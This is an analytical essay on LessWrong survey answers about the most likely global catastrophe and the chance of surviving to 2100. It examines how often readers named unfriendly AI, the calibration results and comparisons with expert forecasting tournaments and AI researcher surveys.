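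The deadline can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2014, at least 589 people gave a singularity date of 2090 or earlier, but only 244 named AI. So at least 345 people expected a singularity before the deadline and did not name AI.

Timing could have influenced these people too. A reader in 2011 argued that unfriendly AI depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict, while an engineered pandemic might be possible quite soon. The pandemic therefore had more years in which to happen. Suppose a respondent in 2011 thought there was a 60% chance of a singularity by 2100 and a one in six chance that a singularity would kill nearly everyone, which makes a 10% risk from AI. An engineered pandemic with a yearly chance of only 0.12% would also reach 10% over the 89 years to 2100. This respondent would be far more worried about AI than most people in 2011, but could still have named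 the pandemic.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the singularity dates given by people who named AI with those given by everyone else. Anyone could make one from the public files, and it would test the explanation much better than the medians do.

### Likely, terrible or neglected

The question was only about likelihood, so some readers who named a pandemic may have cared more about AI. A reader in 2011 argued that how much someone should worry about a disaster depends partly on what they can do about it. On this view, a selfish person has little reason to worry about a disaster that will kill everyone regardless, and more reason to prepare for one that some people will survive. An altruist should pay less attention to dangers that well-funded and sensible people are already working on, and more to dangers that nobody is funding, even if those dangers are less likely.

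The discussion then turned to whether friendly AI might be worth building even if unfriendly AI was a minor risk. One reader thought so, because a friendly AI could prevent the other disasters. A second asked how an unfriendly AI could be too weak to kill humanity if a friendly one was powerful enough to save it. A third answered with an imaginary case:

- Without advanced AI, other problems will kill everyone in 2100.
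- If unfriendly AI comes first, it will kill everyone.
- If friendly AI comes first, and before 2100, it will save everyone.
- Friendly AI is not much harder to build than unfriendly AI.

In this world, people who do nothing will die of something other than AI, so unfriendly AI is not the main threat, but only friendly AI can save them. The second reader conceded the point. Someone else objected that if friendly AI was fifty years away and other dangers only ten or twenty, people had to deal with those dangers directly or they would never reach friendly AI. The objector still thought it sensible for a few of the world's seven billion people to start on the harder problem early.

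Readers had a similar argument about pandemics after the 2014 survey. One noticed that a pandemic had come first yet again, although the community had made almost no effort to prevent one, and resolved to do more. Another replied that the United States already spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on AI risk, so a typical LessWrong reader could add very little. "Let the WHO do its work," they wrote, and recommended turning to risks that got less attention. (A third reader proposed building more AIs so that pandemics would lose their lead.)

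In 2014, many people did separate likelihood from importance. At least a quarter of the 1,412 people who rated their agreement with MIRI's mission, or about 353, gave it a 5, the highest mark. Only 244 people named AI, so at least a hundred of those who gave a 5 did not name unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. The number is probably much higher, because some of those who named AI must have given MIRI a lower mark.

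### Had the Institute failed to make its case?

The reader who raised this possibility considered 16.5% a poor result for the Institute. The best-known reply was an ironic remark that if 83.5% had named unfriendly AI instead, people would probably have taken that as evidence of groupthink.

The joke makes a fair point, since someone who would have held any result against the Institute can't learn anything from the survey. But a low figure would suggest that readers were unconvinced, and a very high one that they weren't thinking for themselves. A figure in between is roughly what one would expect if readers took AI seriously and still made up their own minds.

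After seeing the count, the reader who had expected people on the site to overestimate the danger of AI thought this bias was smaller than they had supposed. They still saw almost no chance that the site was biased toward underestimating the danger, so they continued to treat its opinion of AI risk as somewhat too high.

If bad communication were the main problem, people who had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences should have named AI much more often than people who had not. They may have named it more often, but not by an overwhelming margin. In 2011, 420 respondents had read about three quarters or more of the Sequences, and 180 respondents named AI. Even if all 180 were among those heavy readers, the other 240 (57%) gave a different answer or none. In 2014, the same calculation gives at least 425 of 669 heavy readers, or 64%.

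Readers could accept what the Sequences say about unfriendly AI and still name another risk, such as an engineered pandemic. As one reader pointed out, the Sequences do not necessarily claim that unfriendly AI is the most worrying risk, only that it is a serious one.

Another question in the same survey offers only weak support for the idea that the crowd was right about catastrophes. Alexander had asked when Isaac Newton published the *Principia Mathematica*, and although the guesses in *2011 Survey Results* ran from 1250 to 1960, their average was 1687, the correct year. He took this to demonstrate the wisdom of crowds. Guesses about Newton can average out well because most people know roughly when he lived, and some guess too early while others guess too late. Respondents had no comparable knowledge of how the century would end, and many had learned about AI from the same few writers,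 so their mistakes could easily all have been in the same direction.

### Readers with closer ties to the site

The best evidence about who named AI comes from a reader who reanalysed the 2011 answers and posted the findings in the comments. To compare the opinions of committed members with those of casual visitors, this commenter measured commitment by karma, how much of the Sequences a person had read and how long the person had been in the community. People who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, so the commenter put them on a common scale and averaged them into a single score. The commenter then compared this score with the answers to about two dozen questions, using the 822 respondents who had given their probabilities as percentages.

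People with closer ties were more likely to name unfriendly AI. They also thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe, expected the singularity sooner and were more likely to give a date for it. All these differences were significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. To compare when people expected the singularity, the commenter had to limit the influence of extreme dates.

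Some differences could have passed the test by luck, but at the 1% level one would expect fewer than one across two dozen questions, and the commenter reported about fifteen. All but one remained when the commenter left out time in the community and used only karma and reading. The exception was politics, where long-standing members were more libertarian, perhaps because many had come from Overcoming Bias, whose readers were relatively libertarian.

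The commenter did not report the size of the difference over AI. In a group of 822, a correlation of only about 0.09 is significant at the 1% level, but it would be almost useless for predicting any one person's answer. For questions with several possible answers, the commenter used a looser method, checking whether the answers as a whole differed significantly and, if so, reporting whichever category stood out. The significance level therefore applies to the whole list of disasters, while the statement about AI rests on the commenter's reading of the numbers.

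Committed members expected the singularity sooner, so fewer of them would have ruled out AI as coming after the deadline. This may partly explain why they named AI more often, but the commenter did not check whether they still named it more often than other respondents who gave similar dates.

### Were programmers biased towards AI risk?

In a later discussion, a reader argued that any community interested in a subject will tend to think it the most important thing in the world. Computer scientists should therefore be especially likely to consider unfriendly AI the biggest problem, and LessWrong had many of them.

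Another reader checked this against the 2012 survey. Of the respondents in AI, practical computing or other academic computer science, 14.4% named unfriendly AI, compared with 13.5% of all respondents by Alexander's figures. The computing group also named the engineered pandemic more often than unfriendly AI, at 23.7%, even though neither their work nor the site had much to do with biology.

The comparison slightly understates the difference, because the figure for all respondents includes the programmers. Roughly 480 people in 2012 had a computing field, so about 69 of them named AI. That leaves about 91 of the other 715 respondents, or 12.7%. The gap of 1.7 percentage points is still smaller than the roughly two points by which groups of this size typically differ by chance. Any bias towards AI among LessWrong's programmers was too small for this survey to detect.

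The result is much weaker evidence about AI specialists, who made up only about 39 of the 480. If they had named AI twice as often as the other programmers, the figure for the whole group would have risen by only about one point.

It also doesn't fully answer the original argument. The first reader had said that LessWrong's overall figure, which they remembered as 14.5%, was very high compared with most communities. Programmers and non-programmers on the site might have agreed because they had all read the same essays, while programmers elsewhere thought differently. Neither reader had figures for any other community.

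### A sign error in the 2014 results

The commenter's finding that committed members were more worried about catastrophe seems to conflict with what Alexander wrote three years later. In *2014 Survey Results* he noticed that several beliefs tended to go together, including support for MIRI's mission, belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and confidence that some people then alive would live to 1,000. He described this pattern as agreement with the Sequences. To his surprise, belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with most of these beliefs.

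He had probably read the variable backwards, as had happened with the 2013 data. It was labelled "P Global Catastrophic Risk", but its mean was 72% and its median 80%. The median answer to the survival question in 2011 was also 80%. The organisers of the 2016 survey, who based their form on Alexander's from 2014, asked for the probability that humanity "will make it to 2100" without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports a mean of 76% and a median of 80%. If the 2014 variable had measured the chance of catastrophe, readers would have had to become extremely pessimistic for one survey and then recover.

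Alexander had also said his draft of the 2014 form was much the same as the previous year's, so he probably did not reverse the question. Readers checked the results in some detail, and one noticed that May was missing from the list of birth months, but apparently no commenter pointed out the sign.

Read correctly, the correlations agree with the 2011 analysis:

| Compared with the estimated chance of survival | Correlation | People |
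|---|---|---|
| Agreement with MIRI's mission | −0.174 | 1,359 |
| Donations to MIRI and CFAR | −0.132 | 982 |
| Chance that someone now alive reaches 1,000 | −0.132 | 1,373 |
| Chance that many-worlds is true | −0.114 | 1,243 |

People who supported MIRI's mission more strongly thought survival less likely, so they were more worried about a catastrophe, as one would expect.

The correlation of −0.174 is weak, with support for MIRI's mission accounting for about 3% of the variation in survival estimates. Given the spread of answers to both questions, a person who rated the mission one point higher would on average put the chance of survival about four percentage points lower. Many of MIRI's strongest supporters must have been more optimistic about survival than many of its critics.

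With 1,359 people, chance would almost never produce a correlation of this size, but confused answers might, as they apparently did in another analysis of the 2014 data. A reader compared people's scores on the general-knowledge questions with their belief in many-worlds, and found that the worst scorers all gave many-worlds a tiny probability, apparently because they had typed fractions where the form asked for percentages. When the reader dropped the 30 lowest scorers, the relationship reversed.

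The same mistake is unlikely to explain the figure for MIRI. If 5% of respondents typed .8 when they meant an 80% chance of survival, they could produce a correlation of −0.174 by themselves only by rating MIRI's mission about 1.3 points higher than everyone else did on a five-point scale. The mistake can't explain the negative correlations with many-worlds and long life either, because people who type fractions for both questions push a correlation upwards.

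Even with the sign corrected, the figure is about catastrophe in general, not AI specifically. MIRI's supporters may have been more worried because of AI, or people who think this century is dangerous may be more willing to support any organisation that works on such dangers.

### Persuasion, conformity or departure?

Committed members named AI more often, perhaps because they had read the arguments and found them convincing, or because they had picked up the opinions of the people around them. People who thought the subject silly may also have left before they had read much or earned any karma, leaving those who had agreed from the start.

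Reading the Sequences may have persuaded people to fear AI, but the same link would appear if people who already feared AI were more willing to read hundreds of essays by someone who shared their fear. Comparing the surveys gives persuasion little support. Between 2011 and 2012, the share of respondents who had read most of the Sequences rose from 39% to 43%, while AI's share of the vote fell. This is not strong evidence against persuasion, because different people took the two surveys, but a large effect of reading on opinions about AI should have been noticeable.

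Karma could have encouraged conformity, since other readers award it. Someone who often dismissed AI risk might have received fewer upvotes, and someone who wanted upvotes might have avoided the subject or come to share the popular view. The survey was anonymous, so respondents had no need to pretend, but people can also sincerely adopt a group's opinions.

The answers about cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, count somewhat against conformity. Alexander regarded belief in cryonics as part of agreeing with the Sequences. If committed members had just absorbed the site's favourite ideas, they should have been more confident than newcomers that cryonics would work. In the 2011 analysis, they were less likely than newcomers to give it a chance above 50%, and equally likely to give it a chance below 10%. One reader suggested that they doubted cryonics because they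 expected a catastrophe to destroy the frozen bodies along with everyone else. The commenter checked and found that people's answers about cryonics and about survival were unrelated.

Even so, committed members were more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it, so their behaviour was closer to what the site encouraged than their stated beliefs were. They may have been conforming, or they may have thought a small chance of revival was worth paying for.

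The explanation that readers left is the hardest to test, because people who leave don't take the survey. Many readers came and went, and Alexander estimated that about 300 of the 1,200 respondents in 2012 were new. In the comments on the 2011 results, one reader suggested asking people which of their opinions had changed after reading the Sequences. Someone objected that the answer "nothing" would not distinguish people who had agreed all along from people who remained unconvinced. The first reader then realised that Alexander had a larger problem, because he would also need answers from people who had read the Sequences and not stayed.

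Alexander could at least have compared the answers of people who took more than one survey. Respondents in 2014 could enter a private key, a phrase that let them claim a prize without giving their name. A reader of that year's draft survey proposed also asking for the key people had used in the previous survey, which would have let Alexander match their answers. The published results show only whether people had taken an earlier survey, and Alexander deleted the keys before he released the data.

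## How likely did readers think a catastrophe was, and how much of that was AI?

In all five surveys, the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The mean was between 68% and 73%. The implied chance of a catastrophe is therefore 20% by the median and 27% to 32% by the mean. Alexander never asked how much of this risk came from AI, but the answers to his two questions together put some limits on what respondents could have thought.

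The 2011 figures below come from *2011 Survey Results* and the 2014 figures from *2014 Survey Results*. The rest come from Alexander's write-ups for the other years.

| Survey | Answers | Mean chance of survival | Median | Middle half of answers | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not stated | 73.1% | 80% | not stated | 26.9% |
| 2011 | not stated | 67.6% | 80% | 50–90% | 32.4% |
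| 2012 | 1,095 | 71.1% | 80% | 55–90% | 28.9% |
| 2013 | 1,502 | 72.9% | 80% | 60–95% | 27.1% |
| 2014 | 1,394 | 72.1% | 80% | 55–90% | 27.9% |

For someone answering in 2011, a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.25% a year if the danger stays constant. The median stayed at 80%, but opinion could still have shifted a little, because most people evidently gave round numbers. Every quartile Alexander published for this question is a multiple of five.

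### Why the mean is gloomier than the median

Half of the respondents in 2014 answered between 80% and 100%. The other half's answers were spread more widely, from 0% to 80%, and a quarter of all respondents answered 55% or less. These low answers reduce the mean but hardly affect the median.

The published quartiles allow a rough estimate of the lowest quarter's answers. If the answers in each of the other three quarters averaged about the middle of their range, the lowest quarter must have put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at about 41% on average to produce the overall mean of 72.1%. Those respondents therefore saw a nearly 60% chance of a catastrophe, and they account for just over half of the group's average risk. Some of them were presumably optimists who typed .8 for 80% or answered the misleading heading, so the real estimate of the risk is probably somewhat lower.

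Typing errors may also explain why 2011 has the lowest mean. People who type decimals instead of percentages lower the mean most on questions where most answers are high. Alexander remarked in 2011 that most answers were within a point or two of those from 2009, which he took as a sign that he was measuring settled opinion, but survival fell by 5.5 points. His list of changes for the next form included "very very clear instructions" to use percentages. In 2012 the mean rose on all three probability questions that had a median of 80% or more in 2011: survival by 3.5 points, intelligent life elsewhere in the universe by 4.8 and man-made global warming by 8.4.

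If one person in twenty typed a decimal instead of a percentage in 2011, that alone would account for the difference between the 2011 and 2012 mean estimates of survival. Up to 12% of the people in the 2011 public file may have done so, judging by how many a reader left out when reanalysing it. From 2012 to 2014 the means differ by less than two points, which is about what chance would produce.

Answers varied widely, though not unusually so for these surveys. In 2014, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 45% or more. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was about 25 percentage points in each of the four years for which Alexander gave it. By comparison, the 2014 standard deviations were 38 points for the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy and 30 for the many-worlds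 interpretation. One reader of the 2009 results complained that many people had given probabilities above 99% on very little information, and named existential risk as one of the two worst cases.

### The limits on AI's share

The mean is a better starting point than the median for estimating how much of this risk respondents attributed to AI. If each respondent divides their total risk among several disasters, the mean probabilities of those disasters add up to the mean total, which is not true of medians.

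Suppose that at most one such catastrophe will happen before 2100, and that it will be one of the eight disasters on Alexander's list. A respondent who named unfriendly AI thought it at least as likely as any of the other seven, so they must have given AI at least one eighth of their total probability of catastrophe. Someone with a total of 28% could have given AI anything from about 3.5%, very slightly more than each of the other disasters, to the whole 28%.

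A respondent who named something other than AI as the most likely catastrophe could have given AI anywhere from none to half of the total probability. With a total of 28%, for example, they might have put an engineered pandemic just above 14%, AI just below 14% and everything else at zero.

Let *C* be the average probability of a catastrophe, and let *f* be the share of respondents who named AI among those who chose a listed disaster. If people who named AI were on average no more or less worried than the others, the average probability of an AI catastrophe lies between these limits:

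- lowest: *f* × *C* ÷ 8
- highest: *f* × *C* + (1 − *f*) × *C* ÷ 2

In 2014, 244 of the 1,386 people who chose a listed disaster named AI, so *f* was 17.6%. *C* was 27.9%. The lowest possible average is about 0.6%, which is 17.6% of 3.5%. The highest is about 16%, which is the sum of 4.9% from the people who named AI and 11.5% from everyone else.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Mean chance of catastrophe | Lowest average for AI | Highest average for AI |
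|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 18.3% | 32.4% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2012 | 14.7% | 28.9% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 2013 | 15.4% | 27.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 2014 | 17.6% | 27.9% | 0.6% | 16% |

Neither end of the range is believable. The 2014 average for an AI catastrophe could be 0.6% only if everyone who named AI thought all eight disasters about equally likely and everyone else thought an AI catastrophe impossible. It could be 16% only if everyone who named AI dismissed the other seven disasters, and the more than 1,100 people who named something else all thought AI almost exactly as likely as their first choice and dismissed the other six.

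Multiplying AI's share of the vote by the average risk of catastrophe gives an average AI risk of 4.9% for 2014. This assumes that every respondent put all of their risk on the disaster they named, but few people can have been so sure. If those who named AI gave it a quarter of their risk and everyone else gave it a twentieth, the average would be 2.4%. If the shares were 60% and 20%, it would be 7.5%. A few per cent is therefore a reasonable guess, but it depends on assumptions about how respondents divided their risk, which nobody can check.

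### How much the assumptions matter

The people who named AI may have been more pessimistic than average, since in 2011 those with closer ties to the site both named AI more often and thought survival less likely. If those who named AI in 2014 put the chance of a catastrophe at 40%, the figure for everyone else would be about 25%, and the limits would be 0.9% and 17.5%, hardly different from before. The upper limit would rise only to 22.7% if all 244 people who named AI had been certain of a catastrophe, and would fall to 13.9% if they had all been certain of survival.

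The assumption that only one disaster happens is more important. If a respondent thought two or more independent disasters could strike before 2100, the disasters' separate probabilities would add up to more than the total. The effect is small at this level of risk. Two equally likely, independent disasters need a probability of 15.1% each to produce a total of 27.9%, compared with 13.9% each if they can't both happen. The limit doesn't apply at all to someone who expected one disaster to cause another. A respondent who named nuclear war but thought AI would probably cause it could have attributed nearly all of the risk to AI.

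The lower limit would fall if readers considered disasters missing from Alexander's list. Someone who had a dozen dangers beyond the list in mind, each slightly less likely than AI, could have named AI as the most likely while giving it only a twentieth of the total probability. This makes little practical difference, since the lower limit is already below 1%.

The calculation also combines answers from slightly different groups of people, since 1,394 answered the survival question and 1,386 chose a listed disaster. The typing errors affect it too. If answers typed as decimals raised the 2014 average risk by four points, the corrected upper limit would be about 14%.

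### What the raw data could add

The public file for 2014 should contain 1,430 people, since Alexander removed 73 who wanted privacy. An analyst could use it to match each person's choice of disaster with their estimate of the chance of survival. That would make it possible to calculate how worried the people who named AI were, instead of assuming they were as worried as those who named other disasters. The analyst could also see who answered both questions and exclude those who apparently typed decimals.

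The analysis would show where the two limits lie, but it would not bring them much closer together. Whatever the analyst found about the people who named AI, the limits would still be at least about 14 points apart, because most of the uncertainty comes from the people who named something else. If Alexander had also asked for the second most likely disaster, a respondent who named AI neither first nor second could have given it at most a third of their total, instead of half.

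The file is more useful for finding how many people could have thought an AI catastrophe more likely than not. Anyone who named another disaster thought it at least as likely as AI, so they can't have put AI above 50%, assuming at most one disaster occurs. Only the 244 people who named AI could have done so, and only if they also put humanity's chance of survival below 50%. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents put survival that low, because the lower quartile was 55%. If the people who named AI were typical in this respect, no more than about 60 of them, or about 4% of everyone who took the survey, could have expected AI to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. A count from the file would give an exact maximum.

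At least three quarters of all respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. If that was also true of the people who named AI, then by the same reasoning at least 183 of them gave AI a probability of 1.25% or more. Many other respondents may have done so too, including people who named a pandemic.

### Were respondents good at judging their own knowledge?

In every survey, Alexander asked at least one factual question and then asked people how sure they were of their answer. He wanted to measure calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. In a well-calibrated group, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

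| Survey | Subject | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Year Edison patented the light bulb | 26.8% | 30% |
| 2011 | Year Newton published the *Principia* | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| 2012 | Year Thomas Bayes was born | 33.6% | about 16% |
| 2013 | Population of Europe | not published | 18.7% |
| 2014 | Ten general-knowledge questions | 47.9% | 44.0% |

In 2009, people had to name a year within five years of 1880. They did three points better than they expected, but with at most 166 answers, that gap could easily be chance. Alexander was not sure how far to trust the result, because several people had given exactly the right year with 100% confidence and might have looked it up. Another person, who explained in the comments that they did not like guessing, had entered the year 2172 with 0% confidence, which made them perfectly calibrated even though they had not attempted the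 question.

Respondents underestimated themselves again in 2011, this time by more than chance would explain. *2011 Survey Results* compares them with people from the general population who had answered 50 trivia questions in another of Alexander's experiments. LessWrong readers did much better, though he warned that the two tests weren't really comparable. Respondents who thought they were more likely right than wrong had excellent calibration, but calibration was much worse at the extremes. Of the people who gave their answer no chance of being right, 16.7% were right, and of those who claimed to be certain, 28.6% were wrong.

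Alexander called the 2012 results atrocious. People had to give the birth year of Bayes, after whom Bayes' theorem is named, to within 20 years. He was born in 1701, but the median guess was 1780. Of the 118 people who were about 50% sure of their answer, only 17% were right. Alexander hoped lurkers had dragged the results down, so he looked separately at about 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma. They did just as badly. He also wondered whether it was a bad question, since Bayesian statistics feels modern and people would therefore place Bayes too late.

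The following year's question about Europe produced a similar pattern. Respondents had to come within 10% of 739 million, and 15.4% of those who were about 50% sure succeeded. Their median guess was 500 million, roughly the population of the European Union at the time, so some of them may have been thinking of the EU instead of the whole continent. Others used the wrong units, and Alexander deleted 40 answers that implied fewer than ten million or more than eight billion Europeans.

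### One question or ten?

A single question is a poor test of calibration because it may mislead nearly everyone. Even someone who is perfectly calibrated over thousands of questions will look overconfident on the few that do. The four results from 2009 to 2013 could therefore reflect Alexander's choice of questions as much as the respondents' judgement.

He asked ten questions in 2014, and the results support this explanation. A reader who reanalysed the answers in the comments on *2014 Survey Results* compared how sure people were with how often they were right. These were the questions on which they were most underconfident and most overconfident:

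| Question | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Which Norse god was called the All-Father? | 75% | 87% |
| In which state was President Obama born? | 71% | 82% |
| Which planet is the densest? | 35% | 18% |
| What is the best-selling computer game? | 22% | 7% |

Alexander looked at each question separately and concluded that everyone was "horrendously" underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. On the computer game question, for example, people who were 50% sure were right only 13% of the time. But the errors largely cancel out across the ten questions. The reader found that the average person expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40. For each ten-percentage-point rise in stated confidence, the share of correct answers rose by 9.1 points, close to the ten that perfect calibration would produce.

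The reader marked more generously than Alexander. Accepting common misspellings such as "Mitochondira" gave the average person another 0.15 correct answers. The reader also limited the analysis to 1,141 people who had filled in every calibration question and appeared to have understood the format, which removed some of the worst apparent scores. The lowest scorer in the many-worlds comparison, for example, had answered nine of the ten questions correctly but apparently typed fractions instead of percentages.

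The two analysts disagreed about the site's veterans. Alexander wrote that they did no better than newcomers. The reader found that people who had read the Sequences were overconfident by 0.23 questions out of ten and those with at least 1,000 karma by 0.14, compared with 0.39 for everyone. When the reader combined nine signs of involvement into one score, its correlation with overconfidence was statistically significant but only −0.085. The reader also noted that the computer game question alone could account for the high-karma group's remaining overconfidence. Committed members were more worried about AI than other respondents, but such a small advantage is little reason to trust their opinion over everyone else's.

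Overconfident people did not give noticeably different answers about catastrophe. Apart from test scores, the reader found that overconfidence was significantly related only to views on the minimum wage and the chance that cryonics would work. Even a correlation of 0.08 between overconfidence and the estimated chance of survival would have been significant in a group this size, so leaving out the most overconfident respondents would hardly change the average risk.

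### Why trivia is a poor guide to catastrophe

Good calibration on trivia means that people can tell what they know from what they don't. They can have this skill without knowing how to weigh arguments about viruses, weapons and machines that did not yet exist, which the survival question required.

Practice helps with trivia because people quickly learn whether they were right. Alexander noted that even a little training can make someone very well calibrated. People can't practise this way on catastrophes that kill 90% of humanity, since none has happened in recorded history.

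People who are well calibrated over many questions can also share a mistake on one. In 2014, readers were only slightly overconfident across the ten calibration questions, but they were three times as confident as they should have been about the best-selling computer game. The survival question is also a single question, so readers could all have been far too worried, or not worried enough, and the calibration questions, on subjects such as planets and Norse gods, would not have shown it.

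One item from 2013 was closer to a real forecast. Alexander offered a small cash prize and let each respondent either cooperate, which raised its value for whoever won, or defect, which lowered its value but improved their own chance of winning. He also asked respondents for a range they were 90% sure would contain the percentage who cooperated. In fact, 71.6% cooperated, and only 346 of the 647 usable ranges (53.5%) included that figure. Respondents were much too sure of how other LessWrong readers would behave in the same survey. This is only one question, but it gives no reason to expect better forecasts about the whole world over nearly ninety years.

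The trivia results justify some suspicion of extreme answers. In 2011, more than a quarter of the people who claimed to be certain of their answer about Newton were wrong, although the question had a known answer that many of them had probably come across. In 2013, a quarter of respondents gave humanity at least a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, with much less evidence to rely on.

Even the outcome in 2100 will not show much about who judged the risk well. If humanity avoids a catastrophe, a reader who gave that outcome a 98% chance will have done only slightly better than one who gave it 80%, because both expected it. If a catastrophe happens, the second reader will have given it ten times the probability that the first did, 20% rather than 2%.

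## How did the answers compare with outside experts' figures?

Sandberg and Bostrom's survey at Oxford's Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in July 2008 is the closest outside match to Alexander's questions and uses the same deadline, 2100. They circulated it informally among the participants and published the medians and a plot of the individual answers, but did not state how many people responded.

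| Disaster | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The last column shows why AI ranks below an engineered pandemic as a cause of a billion deaths but above it as a cause of extinction. Taken at face value, the medians imply that an AI capable of killing a billion people would kill everyone, while an engineered pandemic on that scale would cause extinction only one time in five.

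Whether AI or the pandemic comes first at LessWrong's 90% threshold depends on how quickly the pandemic's figure falls from 10% to 2%. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a billion deaths would have been 15% of humanity. If the chance falls steadily as the share of people killed rises, it is about 3% at the 90% mark, and AI comes first. If the chance instead falls by the same amount each time the number of survivors halves, it is still almost 9% at the 90% mark, well ahead of AI, because going from 5.7 billion survivors to 670 million takes about three halvings and going from there to 5,000 takes another 17. The second assumption seems more realistic, since the last survivors of a pandemic would be the hardest to infect. A person could therefore agree with the conference about extinction and still name the pandemic on Alexander's form.

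The wording slightly favoured a higher figure for AI, because participants estimated the total number of people killed by superintelligent AI but only the number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom also advised treating the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this would have made the medians too high.

Nanotechnology ranked much higher among attendees of the Oxford conference than on LessWrong, where no more than 4.2% of respondents ever named it. This may be partly because the conference separated nanotechnology weapons from accidents. Alexander's 2013 label, "nanotech/grey goo", suggests an accident, and attendees gave nanotechnology accidents only a 1% chance of killing a billion people.

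### Did later forecasters put the pandemic first?

In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put AI ahead of engineered pandemics at both a low and a high threshold. The tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two. From June to October, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward their accuracy, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

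The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post on the EA Forum, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

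| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts in each of the first four rows are specialists in that danger, so the AI and pathogen figures come from different people. But Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including specialists in other fields, thought pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to kill 10% of people or to cause extinction. Since AI was rated more likely than engineered pathogens to cause each of these outcomes, it would almost certainly have been rated more likely to kill 90% of people too.

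The threshold still mattered for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Some argued that a nuclear war would spare people in remote places such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. A few made a similar argument about AI, saying it would gain little from hunting down millions of people in such places.

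The tournament is weak evidence that LessWrong readers had the order wrong in 2011–2014. The forecasters had seen another eight years of progress in AI, and only seven specialists in biological risk gave final estimates for the worst pandemics. The organisers also kept questions about those pandemics out of the team discussions, in case participants came up with dangerous ideas, and asked them in separate surveys. The experts were not entirely outsiders, either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose membership overlaps with LessWrong's, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

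Participants also distinguished how likely a danger was from how important it was, as some LessWrong readers had in 2011. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### What did AI researchers think?

Surveys of AI researchers usually asked only about AI, and often about a different event than the LessWrong surveys did. The one closest in time to Alexander's 2011 survey took place at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence that January. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Sandberg 2011) reports that the median participant gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Many participants thought that both very good and very bad outcomes were quite likely. LessWrong's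 median date for a singularity that year was 2080, so its readers don't seem to have expected faster progress than this group did, though a singularity is a bigger event than human-level AI.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people with some claim to expertise a questionnaire that asked directly about disaster. Alexander summarised the results years later in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten. Technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, and people in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, at around 20%.

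Those figures apply only if human-level AI exists at some point, so a forecast for 2100 also has to allow for the chance that it won't exist by then. If it has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, roughly what the 2011 conference's dates suggest, the figures fall to about 5% and 14%. Both are within the range of 0.6% to 16% that is consistent with LessWrong's answers for the average reader in 2014. But an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, so even the adjusted figures describe a different event from the one LessWrong readers were asked about.

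The tournament shows how much a condition like this can matter. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI had been 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% with the assumption.

The largest of these surveys is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent received a random one of three versions of a question about extinction. The basic version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave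 a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

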